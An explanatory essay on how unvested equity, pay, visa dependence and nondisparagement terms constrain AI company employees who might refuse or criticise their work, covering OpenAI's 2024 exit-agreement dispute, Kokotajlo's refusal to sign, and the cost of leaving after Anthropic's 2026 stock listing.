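# Equity, pay, visas and nondisparagement terms as constraints on AI workers' refusal

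## What can hold an AI company employee back from refusing?

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems think those systems could do enormous harm. Several have resigned over this, but others have stayed, and the terms of their employment may be part of the reason. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, pay their staff partly in equity, a share of the company's value that an employee earns only by continuing to work there. Some AI workers hold visas that depend on the job, and some have signed promises not to criticise their employer. If the work is wrong, how much blame they deserve depends partly on whether such terms force them to do it or only give them an incentive to.

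Suppose an engineer a year into a job at an AI company comes to doubt that her team should be building what it is building. She can decline a task, for instance by asking to move off one project while keeping the rest of her work. She can object internally, to her manager or in a memo to colleagues. She can also speak publicly or resign. A fifth way to refuse, turning down the job, was available only before she joined.

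In practice, employees combine speaking out with either staying or resigning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, described a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. That September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and immediately published a post accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. Two of his colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed some of what he had written about the danger while still working at Anthropic.

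The constraints weigh on the five options very unequally:

| Option | Unvested equity | High pay | Visa dependence | Nondisparagement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a task | Only through dismissal | Only through dismissal | Only through dismissal | No |
| Object internally | Only through dismissal | Only through dismissal | Only through dismissal | Seldom |
| Speak publicly | Only through dismissal | Only through dismissal | Only through dismissal | Yes, chiefly after departure |
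| Resign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if leaving on good terms requires signing one |
| Never join | No | Yes, as an offer passed up | No, unless the job was the way into the country | No |

Equity, pay and visa status discourage the first three options only because the company might dismiss an employee for taking them. Turning down a task or writing an angry memo does not in itself forfeit equity or end a visa. Her expected loss is the chance that the company dismisses her, *p*, multiplied by what she would then lose, *L*. Resigning makes that loss certain, which sets *p* at 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that she has $2 million in unvested equity and puts the chance of dismissal for objecting at 5 percent. Her expected loss is $100,000 if she objects and $2 million if she resigns. An employee who argues hard inside the company but will not leave it is therefore not necessarily confused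 or insincere. By the same arithmetic, equity is a poor explanation for silence in a workplace where objecting rarely gets anyone fired.

The "never join" row is nearly empty because a candidate has no equity to forfeit and gives up only the offer. These constraints therefore do little to excuse someone who knew of the danger when she accepted the job.

### Equity, and when it turns into money

Vesting is how an employee gains full rights to equity over time, and a cliff is the minimum period of service before any of it vests. Four years of vesting with a one-year cliff is very common, according to Holloway's *Vesting and Cliffs*, a guide to startup pay. Under this arrangement, an employee who leaves after eleven months gets none of the equity. A quarter of the grant vests at twelve months and another 1/48 vests each month after that, so someone who leaves after three years keeps three quarters.

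When equity has a vesting cliff, how much an employee gives up by leaving depends heavily on when they leave. If a grant vests monthly over four years with a one-year cliff, one more month of work is worth 12/48 of the grant to an employee at the end of month eleven, but only 1/48 a month later. Holloway advises people thinking of leaving before a cliff to consider waiting. That is sensible in most jobs, but an employee who thinks the work is dangerous would have to keep doing it until the cliff.

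Coxon left Anthropic after four months, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). By Coxon's account, employees there must stay six months before any stock vests. If his grant followed the four-year pattern, an eighth of it would have vested two months later. He still held equity in OpenAI, so his case shows that an employee can give up a large grant, but not how someone with no other savings would weigh the choice.

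Competition for staff has led some companies to shorten or drop their vesting cliffs. OpenAI halved its twelve-month cliff in April 2025 and in December reportedly told staff that it would abolish the remaining six months, according to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. The stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity vested. OpenAI was presumably thinking of bold research, but the change also lowers the financial risk of conscientious objection. Employees who refuse work still risk losing the unvested part of their grant, and OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

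Before her equity vests, an employee often holds restricted stock units (RSUs), which the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), defines as a right to receive shares once the holder meets conditions such as length of employment. She owns no shares on the day of the grant. *Equity (Stock)* (2024), an IRS guide for its auditors, describes RSUs as unsecured, unfunded promises to pay cash or stock in the future. An employee who resigns with unvested RSUs gives up something she expected to own. In a clawback, by contrast, the company cancels or takes back what she has already earned.

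OpenAI long paid employees in profit participation units (PPUs), which Sherwood News contrasted with the usual restricted stock units (RSUs) and stock options. A PPU gave its holder a share of profits that might never come. OpenAI's investors similarly bought a claim on a subsidiary's profits instead of ordinary stock. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide from the financial adviser Aspiriant, reports that newer grants are RSUs but still treats PPUs as part of what employees hold.

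Vested equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash because it doesn't trade on a stock exchange. Holders usually sell through a tender offer, in which the company or an outside investor buys at a set price, as Morgan Stanley's *Liquidity Event Glossary of Terms* explains. OpenAI staff have sold PPUs to investors this way. The company largely decides who may take part. Common conditions include a cut-off date for vesting and a limit on how much each holder may sell, according to Carta's *A founder's guide to the tender offer*. The American Bazaar reported that about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, under a rule that made staff wait two years before cashing out.

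Many RSUs have a similar delay. Most US private companies grant them with a "double trigger", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The units vest only after the employee has served the required time and the company has been sold, listed on a stock market or gone through a similar event. Anthropic filed for a listing on October 26, 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that there had been no public market for its shares until then.

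An employee may therefore still depend on the company after she resigns. Even after her equity has fully vested, she can still need a sale, on terms the company sets, to turn it into money. That gives the company some influence over what she says after she leaves.

### Exit papers and visas

A general release is an agreement in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company, usually in return for something such as severance pay. The same document often includes a nondisparagement term, a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information. The term matters mainly after she leaves, when the company can no longer dismiss her for speaking out. An employee who signs for money she had no prior right to has chosen to sell her silence, but if the company makes equity she has already earned depend on her signature, she could lose that equity by refusing.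 OpenAI's exit papers contained such a provision until 2024, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never used it to claw back anyone's vested equity, according to Business Insider.

An employer sponsors a visa by asking the government to let a foreign worker live in the country to do a particular job. That permission ends soon after the job does. Workers on the H-1B, a common US visa for skilled professionals, and in several similar categories can generally stay for up to 60 days after their employment ends, or until their authorised stay runs out if that is sooner. The law firm Seyfarth explains that they can use that time to look for a new employer, apply for another status or prepare to leave. The same rule applies whether the worker quit or was dismissed, according to official guidance reproduced by Temple University. The Department of Homeland Security has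 proposed abolishing the 60-day period, according to Drexel University's *Potential Elimination of the 60-Day Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*.

Each month of vesting leaves less of a given equity grant at risk, though the company can add a new grant. But an engineer on a visa gets the same 60 days in her fourth year as in her fourth month, and by her fourth year she probably has more to leave behind. The same limit applies to her family if their status derives from hers. Her *L* in the sum above includes losses that nobody can sensibly price.

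### What would count as an excuse

What someone would lose by leaving can explain why she stayed without making it any less her fault. Moral philosophers distinguish excuses from justifications. A driver who breaks the speed limit to get a bleeding passenger to hospital has a justification, because speeding was the right thing to do and there is nothing to forgive. A man who shouts at a shop assistant after three nights awake with a sick child has only an excuse. He should not have shouted, but most people would blame him less.

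They also separate duress from inducement. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint acts under duress, because the robber's threat leaves her no acceptable alternative. A cashier who agrees to work on Christmas Day for triple pay responds to an inducement. Even if she wants the money badly, refusing would leave her no worse off than before the manager asked. Duress often excuses wrongdoing, but inducement alone generally does not, so a high fee is no reason for leniency toward a hired thief.

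Offering a very large salary to someone who has other good job options is an inducement on almost any view. Threatening to cancel equity she has already earned looks much more like duress. Unvested equity is harder to classify. Losing it if she leaves can feel like a threat, but she only had the prospect of it because the company offered it on condition that she stay. Whether it counts as an inducement or duress depends on the baseline used to judge if a proposal makes her worse off, and theories of coercion disagree about how to choose that baseline.

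Severe hardship can sometimes justify an employee's decision not to refuse, rather than merely excuse it. If losing her visa would send an engineer's family back to a place where they were in danger, keeping the job might be permissible and need no forgiveness, at least if her own contribution to the harm was small.

### Whether there is anything to excuse

An employee needs an excuse only if her contribution is wrong, and even people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether it is. Coxon charged that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are racing to build powerful AI first, on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. If that theory is true, it justifies their work. Helping a careful developer stay in the lead may be right, whatever the pay, if disaster is less likely than it would be with a careless developer in the lead.

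Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said companies keep building systems that their own developers think could cause human extinction because they fear "less responsible" competitors and face commercial pressure. Only the fear of competitors could justify anyone in building them. Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Someone in his position can believe all that and still consistently think his own work lowers the risk. An engineer whose job is to make the next model more capable needs the further argument that strengthening this particular company does more good than the added capability does harm.

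Coxon's complaint is narrower than the attention it drew might suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. He argues against staying because it means joining the race, and an employee who thinks the race will happen with or without her can reject that argument in good faith.

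Outsiders are divided too. In its filing, Anthropic points to its status as a public benefit corporation, which obliges it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of those it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same filing as playing down the danger, even though the company's core business plan is to have AI improve itself.

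Suppose two Anthropic engineers do the same work on the same team. One is a US citizen with millions in vested stock, and the other is four months into the job on an H-1B. If the argument about careless rivals holds for their work, neither has done wrong by staying. If it fails, both have contributed to something they should have refused, but the newcomer has a much stronger claim to leniency.

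## What happened in OpenAI's 2024 equity dispute?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned if they didn't sign a promise not to criticise the company. Those who signed also had to keep the agreement secret. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the arrangement on May 17 and published many of the documents behind it five days later. By May 23, OpenAI had apologised, said it would never take away vested equity and begun releasing former employees from the promise.

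An employee willing to sign the exit papers could resign and keep all her vested equity, so the papers discouraged her from speaking after she left far more than from leaving.

### How keeping vested equity came to require a signature

OpenAI held its employees' units through a holding company called Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), units normally vested on the common four-year schedule with a one-year cliff. But an employee who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company. If she did not, the agreement reduced her vested units to zero as of the day she left, and she had to return any payouts she was no longer entitled to as a result.

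That clause covers legal claims and does not mention criticism. OpenAI could add a ban on criticism because the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The agreement stopped OpenAI from using the release to remove a few specific rights, such as the right to bring claims over things the company did after the employee left, but freedom to speak was not one of them. An employee who read the agreement closely when she joined could have expected to sign an ordinary waiver when she left, and then received something much broader. Her lawyer might have argued that a "general release of claims" means only a waiver, so OpenAI had no right to cancel the units of someone who offered to sign a plain one, but relying on that argument would have put her equity at risk.

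OpenAI (2024) restated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence in its letter to people who resigned. The release itself had 25 numbered paragraphs. A contract generally needs consideration, meaning something of value that each side gives the other. The only consideration the employee received was keeping her vested units, which she thought she already had.

In exchange, she agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The ban also covered statements about the company's officers, directors and investors, and had no end date. She could have broken the promise even by accurately describing a skipped safety test.

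She also had to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever" from everyone but her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. Piper reported in her first article (quoted in Willison, 2024) that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. This release is worded slightly more narrowly, but OpenAI used more than one version.

Even after a former employee signed, OpenAI could recover whatever she had received under the release, expressly including equity, if it established that she had broken any of these promises. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser generally paid the winner's legal fees. The employee also declared that she was signing "without any duress", but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the same document contained the threat.

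Under the release, a former employee could still give information to state and federal agencies, disclose sexual harassment, and exercise rights under labour law that no private contract can waive. But she could not criticise the company to a journalist, a conference audience or a friend.

Secrecy probably made the threat more effective, because people who had left could not tell colleagues what they had signed, and departing employees could not easily find out whether OpenAI had ever cancelled anyone's equity. But the threat could not influence current employees who had not heard of it. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that one employee who resigned that June wrote on the company's internal chat that news of the provision had left him "shocked and angered". The exit papers are therefore a good explanation for the silence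 of former employees but a poor one for the conduct of current employees.

OpenAI had a second power to cancel vested units. Under the Aestas agreement, it could use this power when it removed someone from the holding company on certain grounds, including a good-faith finding that her continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests. Piper wrote in Vox that the power covered any employee the company terminated, but the end of employment was a separate ground for removal that did not trigger it. Still, a prospective critic could reasonably worry about what OpenAI might consider materially adverse.

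### Seven days to decide

The Aestas agreement gave an employee 60 days to sign a release and keep her units, but the release became void if she did not sign it within seven. She would still have 53 days left, but she would need a new release from OpenAI, since only the company could supply one it would accept.

One person asked for another week to review the documents, and a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks. A representative warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and said the company was only doing things by the book. Piper asked four employment law experts about that reply. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

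Piper found that most of the former employees gave in. One declined to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that he could lose the chance to sell his units rather than the units themselves.

### What exclusion from tender offers would have cost

Under the later exit papers, anyone with vested units who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". CNBC reported that, to take part, a former employee also had to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

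A person in that position would still own her units but could do very little with them. The Aestas agreement barred her from transferring them without the company's consent. It also let the company decide when a tender offer took place, what the price was, how many units people could sell and who could take part. She could not count on income from the units either, because the company had no duty to distribute profits. Finding her own buyer was also risky, because OpenAI warns that unauthorised sales break its transfer restrictions and may lead to the equity being invalidated. The warning also covers "forward" contracts, in which a holder takes money now and promises to hand over the shares later.

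Former employees already sold on worse terms than current ones. In at least two tender offers, they could sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million, and their sales typically took place months later. OpenAI had held three tenders by then, between mid-2021 and March 2024. Suppose three people each held $6 million in vested units and the price never changed. A current employee could sell everything in one round. Someone who had left on good terms would need three rounds, which would take close to three years at that pace. Someone who had refused to sign could sell nothing until the company went public, bought her out or let her take part in a tender.

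In practice the share price moves, and a holder who cannot sell has most of her wealth exposed to one company. Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI to start his own firm, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about his locked-up vested equity because it was such a large part of his net worth. His was an ordinary lock-up, with no dispute over exit papers. Being excluded from tenders as a punishment would have prolonged the same exposure indefinitely.

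It would also have let OpenAI keep saying, truthfully, that it had never clawed back anyone's equity. This is why Piper did not think Altman's assurances about clawbacks were enough.

OpenAI denied treating people this way. A spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed on leaving, and that the company did not expect this to change. Nothing in the reporting shows that OpenAI excluded anyone for refusing to sign. But the statement left open who counted as eligible, and an equal price does not make up for a limit that lets some people sell only a fifth as much as others.

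The company also said it handled former employees separately to avoid delaying sales for current staff and to see how much they would sell before committing to terms for people who had left. It put former employees who had joined competitors in a third group, outside the official tender, because the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same offer. In earlier rounds, that information had included detailed financial data and unannounced dealings with Microsoft. This is a fair reason to exclude competitors' staff from the tender, but it does not explain why someone's eligibility should depend on a promise not to criticise the company.

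Some former employees had the opposite fear, that OpenAI would force them to sell. The Aestas agreement let OpenAI buy out anyone who had left, at any time, for "Fair Market Value". Former employees told CNBC that each time they received a grant, they had sent the US tax authority a form putting its fair market value at $0. They said they had asked the company whether they could therefore lose their units for nothing. The forms gave the value only on the day of the grant, and a grant worth nothing then can be worth millions years later, so they did not establish that OpenAI could pay nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

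Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but that private companies generally leave themselves wide discretion over the resale and repurchase of their equity. This is compatible with Benton-Hayes's point, because many private companies control when their staff can sell, but it is much rarer for them to threaten to cancel equity that staff have already earned.

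### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI by mid-April 2024, did not sign. Before Piper's first article appeared, he explained in a forum thread started by the user simeon_c that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He found the equity he was giving up hard to value but thought it was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least".

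How much hardship a percentage loss causes depends on the total. To use invented figures, a family that loses 85 percent of its wealth still has $600,000 if it started with $4 million, but only $30,000 if it started with $200,000. Kokotajlo told readers that his family was doing fine and asked them not to worry, but he wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Another participant considered raising money to replace a substantial part of what Kokotajlo had lost, to set a precedent for others.

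After refusing, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI, but he kept the right to criticise the company without revealing its secrets. He used that right in June, when he and other current and former employees came forward as a group. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reproduced the New York Times report of their complaints, in which Kokotajlo accused people at OpenAI of "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human can.

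Kokotajlo probably did not lose the units after all. On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. If the company kept its word, refusing cost him far less than he had expected. His choice is still just as good evidence of what someone will give up, because he believed the money was gone when he made it. It would also be unfair to tell those who did sign that they had nothing to fear, because they had no such assurance at the time.

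### OpenAI's apology and what it changed

Altman responded on May 18, the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign a separation agreement or a nondisparagement term. He acknowledged that OpenAI's earlier exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity, which he said should never have been in any document or communication. He took the blame, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have," and said it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

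Within days, OpenAI issued a fuller statement, saying that it had not taken away vested equity, even from people who did not sign, and never would. It said it was removing nondisparagement terms from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the terms they had already signed "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Former employees with mutual terms therefore remained bound by them, though some might have wanted to keep OpenAI's promise in place.

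It is unclear how many people that exception left out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. By the end of July, OpenAI had told US senators that it had voided the terms for all current and former employees. It may have extended the release by then, or it may have made a general statement that didn't mention the mutual agreements.

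Piper considered the fuller statement a huge step forward from Altman's post but incomplete, because OpenAI had not yet promised never to exclude people from a tender for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. In late May, a former employee had asked OpenAI under what circumstances, if any, it would exclude people from a tender or force them to sell. He told CNBC in June that he was still waiting for a reply.

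Later that month, OpenAI changed its stock sale rules in a document shared through its equity software. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former employees would now have the same sales limit, and that people who had joined competitors could take part on the same terms as other former staff. OpenAI also promised not to enforce any provision forcing people to sell at fair market value, and to revise its documents to match. Current staff kept one advantage, since former employees' sales would be cut back first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

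The new rules applied to the next big sale. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened the terms of a tender offer after criticism of earlier ones, and that the change might allow even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, leaders of its rival Anthropic, to sell any OpenAI shares they held. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had stopped penalising people for where they worked next. But none of the changes CNBC reported removed the company's power to choose who could sell. A former employee who planned to speak out and still had most of their wealth in OpenAI units was therefore relying on the company's stated policy.

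### What the executives knew

Piper's second article cast doubt on the idea that OpenAI's leaders had been unaware of the provision, because their signatures were on the papers.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it meant for vested units |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | OpenAI could cancel them if the holder did not sign a release within 60 days, and could decide who took part in tenders |
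| Exit letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, as general counsel | The employee learned that she had to sign a release to keep them |
| General release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Keeping them was her payment for signing, and OpenAI could recover them if she broke her promises |

Altman's signature appears three times on the last page of the Aestas agreement, each time on behalf of a different party. The signatures prove that he approved a document under which employees could lose vested units, but not that he had read the clause, which is about fifty pages into the kind of dense legal text that chief executives often sign on their lawyers' advice. His denial was also fairly narrow, since it concerned the company's exit documents, which other people had signed. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the Aestas agreement without his knowledge,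 OpenAI did not directly answer.

It is harder to believe that Kwon was unaware, because he was a lawyer and had signed a two-page letter that included the 60-day condition. He did not quite claim ignorance. In a message to staff that Vox obtained, he acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019, wrote that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier, and blamed himself for how long that took. If that is right, OpenAI found the problem before the press did, but it wrote to former employees to release them only after Piper had published.

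Knowing about a clause is also different from intending to use it to silence people. The emails show that OpenAI pressed people to sign a package that included a nondisparagement term. Someone at the company refused requests for more time to consult a lawyer and reminded people of their equity while doing so. When one man resisted anyway, someone replaced the threat of cancellation with a threat to block sales, and Vox could not establish who had authorised that. The documents do not show whether silence was the part of the package OpenAI cared about, or how far up the company that decision went. OpenAI may have wanted a general release so that former employees would not sue, and its lawyers may have added the nondisparagement term out of habit, although habit does not explain the pressure in the emails. OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's units is consistent with that explanation,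 and no evidence in the reporting contradicts the claim.

The dispute over what Altman knew matters less than it might seem for judging the employees. A departing researcher in April 2024 had good reason to believe the threat to her units, whoever had approved it. She could not know what Altman knew, but she had a letter from the company's general counsel saying she had to sign to keep her units and, if she asked for time, perhaps an email confirming it.

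### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

On July 1, 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC. Warren and Trahan (2024), a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, is a useful guide to their complaint. The whistleblowers accused OpenAI of "systemic violations" of an SEC rule against impeding people who want to report possible breaches of securities law. They made four allegations about its agreements with employees:

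- The nondisparagement terms did not exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

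The release that Vox published supports some of the complaint's allegations better than others. Its secrecy paragraph closely matches the third allegation. The evidence on consent is mixed. One paragraph required written permission from the chief operating officer to disclose any proprietary information, a category broad enough to include staffing and company policies, but under another, nothing in the agreement stopped an employee from giving information to a federal agency. That second paragraph also weakens the first allegation, at least for this document. The employee waived any recovery if an agency pursued claims on her behalf, but it is less clear that this covered a reward paid by the SEC itself. The complaint also concerned OpenAI's other agreements, so the release alone cannot settle whether the complaint was right.

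The whistleblowers knew that OpenAI was already rewriting its documents but still argued that enforcement was "critical". Otherwise, they reasoned, AI companies would keep signalling to employees that they must honour a "code of silence". A former employee who has received a release letter can speak, but she may still remember how the company behaved when it thought outsiders wouldn't find out.

Senators Schatz, Luján, Welch, Warner and King wrote to Altman about the issue on July 22. Kwon replied on July 31 that OpenAI had voided its nondisparagement terms and had told employees so in May and again in July. He also said that staff had been able to raise AI safety concerns through an anonymous hotline since March, and that the employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Senator Grassley sent his own letter on August 1.

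Warren and Trahan were not satisfied. In a letter of August 8, they asked Altman how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone had suffered for making one. They also asked which document governed if the handbook conflicted with an employee's signed agreements, and gave him until August 22 to reply. They slightly overstated the old terms, saying that departing employees would lose all their vested equity if they criticised OpenAI, when the release gave the company a right to recover it after proving a breach.

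## How much money does an AI employee lose by leaving?

An AI employee who leaves a company forfeits any unvested equity. One who moves to a rival may still lose almost nothing, because the rival also pays in equity and may replace the forfeited amount. A colleague with the same equity who leaves the industry may give up several million dollars.

### What AI companies pay

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, because a company must disclose its equity awards before it lists on a stock exchange. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its outstanding restricted stock units and options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) covered about 2.8 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth $232.5 billion, an average of about $43.9 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5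 Billion* (2026).

That average is a poor guide to what any one person would lose by leaving, because it combines vested and unvested awards and ignores what option holders must pay for their shares. The second problem is small. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put the average option price at $2.91, and subtracting it lowers the figure by only about $1 million per employee.

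The uneven spread matters far more. Cameron cited estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If that is right, someone in the middle of Anthropic's workforce has around $10 million, roughly a quarter of the average. The estimates come from a model, not pay records, but they are compatible with CNBC's separate count of at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more, quoted by Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*.

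OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock pay per employee in 2025 is the better guide to an ordinary grant, because it measures one year's pay rather than wealth built up over several years. A few exceptional packages could still be pulling that average up. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta report stock pay for their whole workforces, so their figures are of little use in estimating what an AI researcher at either company would forfeit. Stock pay at xAI is also hard to isolate, because xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose accounts also cover rockets and satellites.

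Reports of very large offers to individual researchers are even weaker evidence. An offer may never become a signed contract, and the reported total may cover several years and depend on the researcher staying for all of them.

### Working out the cost

The calculation has three parts:

Financial cost of leaving = unvested equity forfeited + salary lost − pay and equity from the next job

All three should cover the same period. A natural choice is the time left until the employee's current grant finishes vesting.

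A hypothetical engineer has a salary of $300,000 and a $4.8 million equity grant that vests monthly over four years with a one-year cliff. After the cliff, she earns $125,000 a month, $100,000 of it in equity. A rival offers her the same salary and a new grant of the same size with no cliff. A nonprofit offers her $180,000 a year and no equity.

| | Leaves after 6 months | Leaves after 18 months | Leaves after 42 months |
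|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity forfeited | $4.80m | $3.00m | $0.60m |
| Salary lost up to month 48 | $1.05m | $0.75m | $0.15m |
| Rival's pay and equity up to month 48 | $5.25m | $3.75m | $0.75m |
| Cost of moving to the rival | $0.60m | $0 | $0 |
| Nonprofit's pay up to month 48 | $0.63m | $0.45m | $0.09m |
| Cost of moving to the nonprofit | $5.22m | $3.30m | $0.66m |

Moving to the rival costs her money only if she leaves at six months, because the cliff makes her lose the $600,000 of equity she has worked for. Without a cliff she would keep it and lose nothing by moving. OpenAI no longer has a cliff, and xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, thought it unlikely that startups in general would follow.

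The cost of joining the nonprofit after 42 months looks low only because the calculation stops at month 48. If her company would have given her another grant of the same size, each further year at the nonprofit costs her $1.32 million. Waiting for a grant to vest doesn't reduce the future pay she gives up by leaving, so an engineer who plans to quit "once I've vested" may still find leaving very expensive.

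These figures also overstate how much spending money she would lose. If tax takes 45 percent of her pay at the AI company and 30 percent at the nonprofit, the cost of moving to the nonprofit at 18 months falls from $3.30 million to about $1.75 million. Unvested equity is also risky, since the share price may fall or the company may dismiss her before it vests. If she values the equity at a quarter less for this risk, the cost falls to about $1.34 million. Discounting for time matters less over 30 months, unless the company is private and she might have to wait years to sell.

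A retention bonus can make leaving more expensive. If the company pays it only to people still employed on a set date, anyone who leaves earlier loses it, as they would unvested equity. If the company pays it at the start, it may require anyone who leaves early to repay some of it. An engineer who must return half of a $500,000 bonus needs $250,000 in cash, and she may already have spent the money on a house.

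### When the company's value rises

An equity grant is usually for a fixed number of shares, so a rise in the share price increases what an employee would forfeit by leaving. If the price has tripled by the time the engineer reaches month 18, her unvested equity is worth $9 million instead of $3 million. If the rival's offer has not changed, the cost of joining it rises from nothing to $6 million, and the cost of joining the nonprofit rises from $3.3 million to $9.3 million. The rival could still match her current pay, but it would have to offer another $6 million even though the price rise has not made her better at the job.

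Her vested shares have tripled too, from $1.8 million to $5.4 million. She would give up more by leaving, but she also needs the money less. A large forfeiture is therefore a fairly good explanation for why someone stays, but much weaker evidence that she can't afford to leave.

Something like this happened at Anthropic on a larger scale. An employee with 50,000 unvested options at the average exercise price of $2.91 would have forfeited about $4 million by resigning when the company listed at $83. Companies usually set the exercise price near the estimated value of an ordinary share on the day of the grant, so nearly all of that $4 million comes from growth in the share value since then. Someone who joined shortly before the listing, with units valued at close to $83 a share, did not benefit from that growth. She would forfeit roughly what a competitor might offer her, so she would lose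 less by changing companies than an early colleague would, but she probably has less saved if she wants to leave the industry.

The share price can also fall. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and $88.30 on their second, cutting the value of each unvested unit by 9 percent. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* cited the AI chip maker Cerebras, whose shares dropped sharply in the six months after it listed.

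Equity also gives staff a financial stake in whether the company slows down. The formula omits this because it counts only what they lose by leaving. According to Fortune (2026), citing Axios, Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. An engineer who argues internally for such a halt is arguing against her own financial interest, even if all her shares have vested. She can remove that conflict without resigning by selling her shares, provided someone is allowed to buy them.

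### Selling shares after leaving

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the company announced the next day that it had sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026). Staff cannot sell all their shares at once because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing. Fore reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and another 35 percent after the company published its 2026 earnings. Someone with 10,000 vested shares could therefore sell 1,000 immediately and 3,500 more in the new year, but would have to wait to sell the remaining 5,500. Staff can sell more shares in stages over the following year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

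The first-day allowance covered former employees as well as current ones, so no one lost the chance to sell that day by resigning. Once the lock-up ends, a former employee can sell vested shares on the exchange without needing the company to arrange a tender offer or include her in it. Anthropic then has much less financial influence over what she says than OpenAI had over people leaving in early 2024.

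For someone whose shares are still vesting, though, a listing makes resigning more expensive in practice. She can sell each new batch soon after it vests, at a price she can look up, so she has less reason to discount its value for risk and delay. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that staff would leave. The listing has made leaving easier for early hires whose grants have mostly vested, but it has given recent hires another reason to stay.

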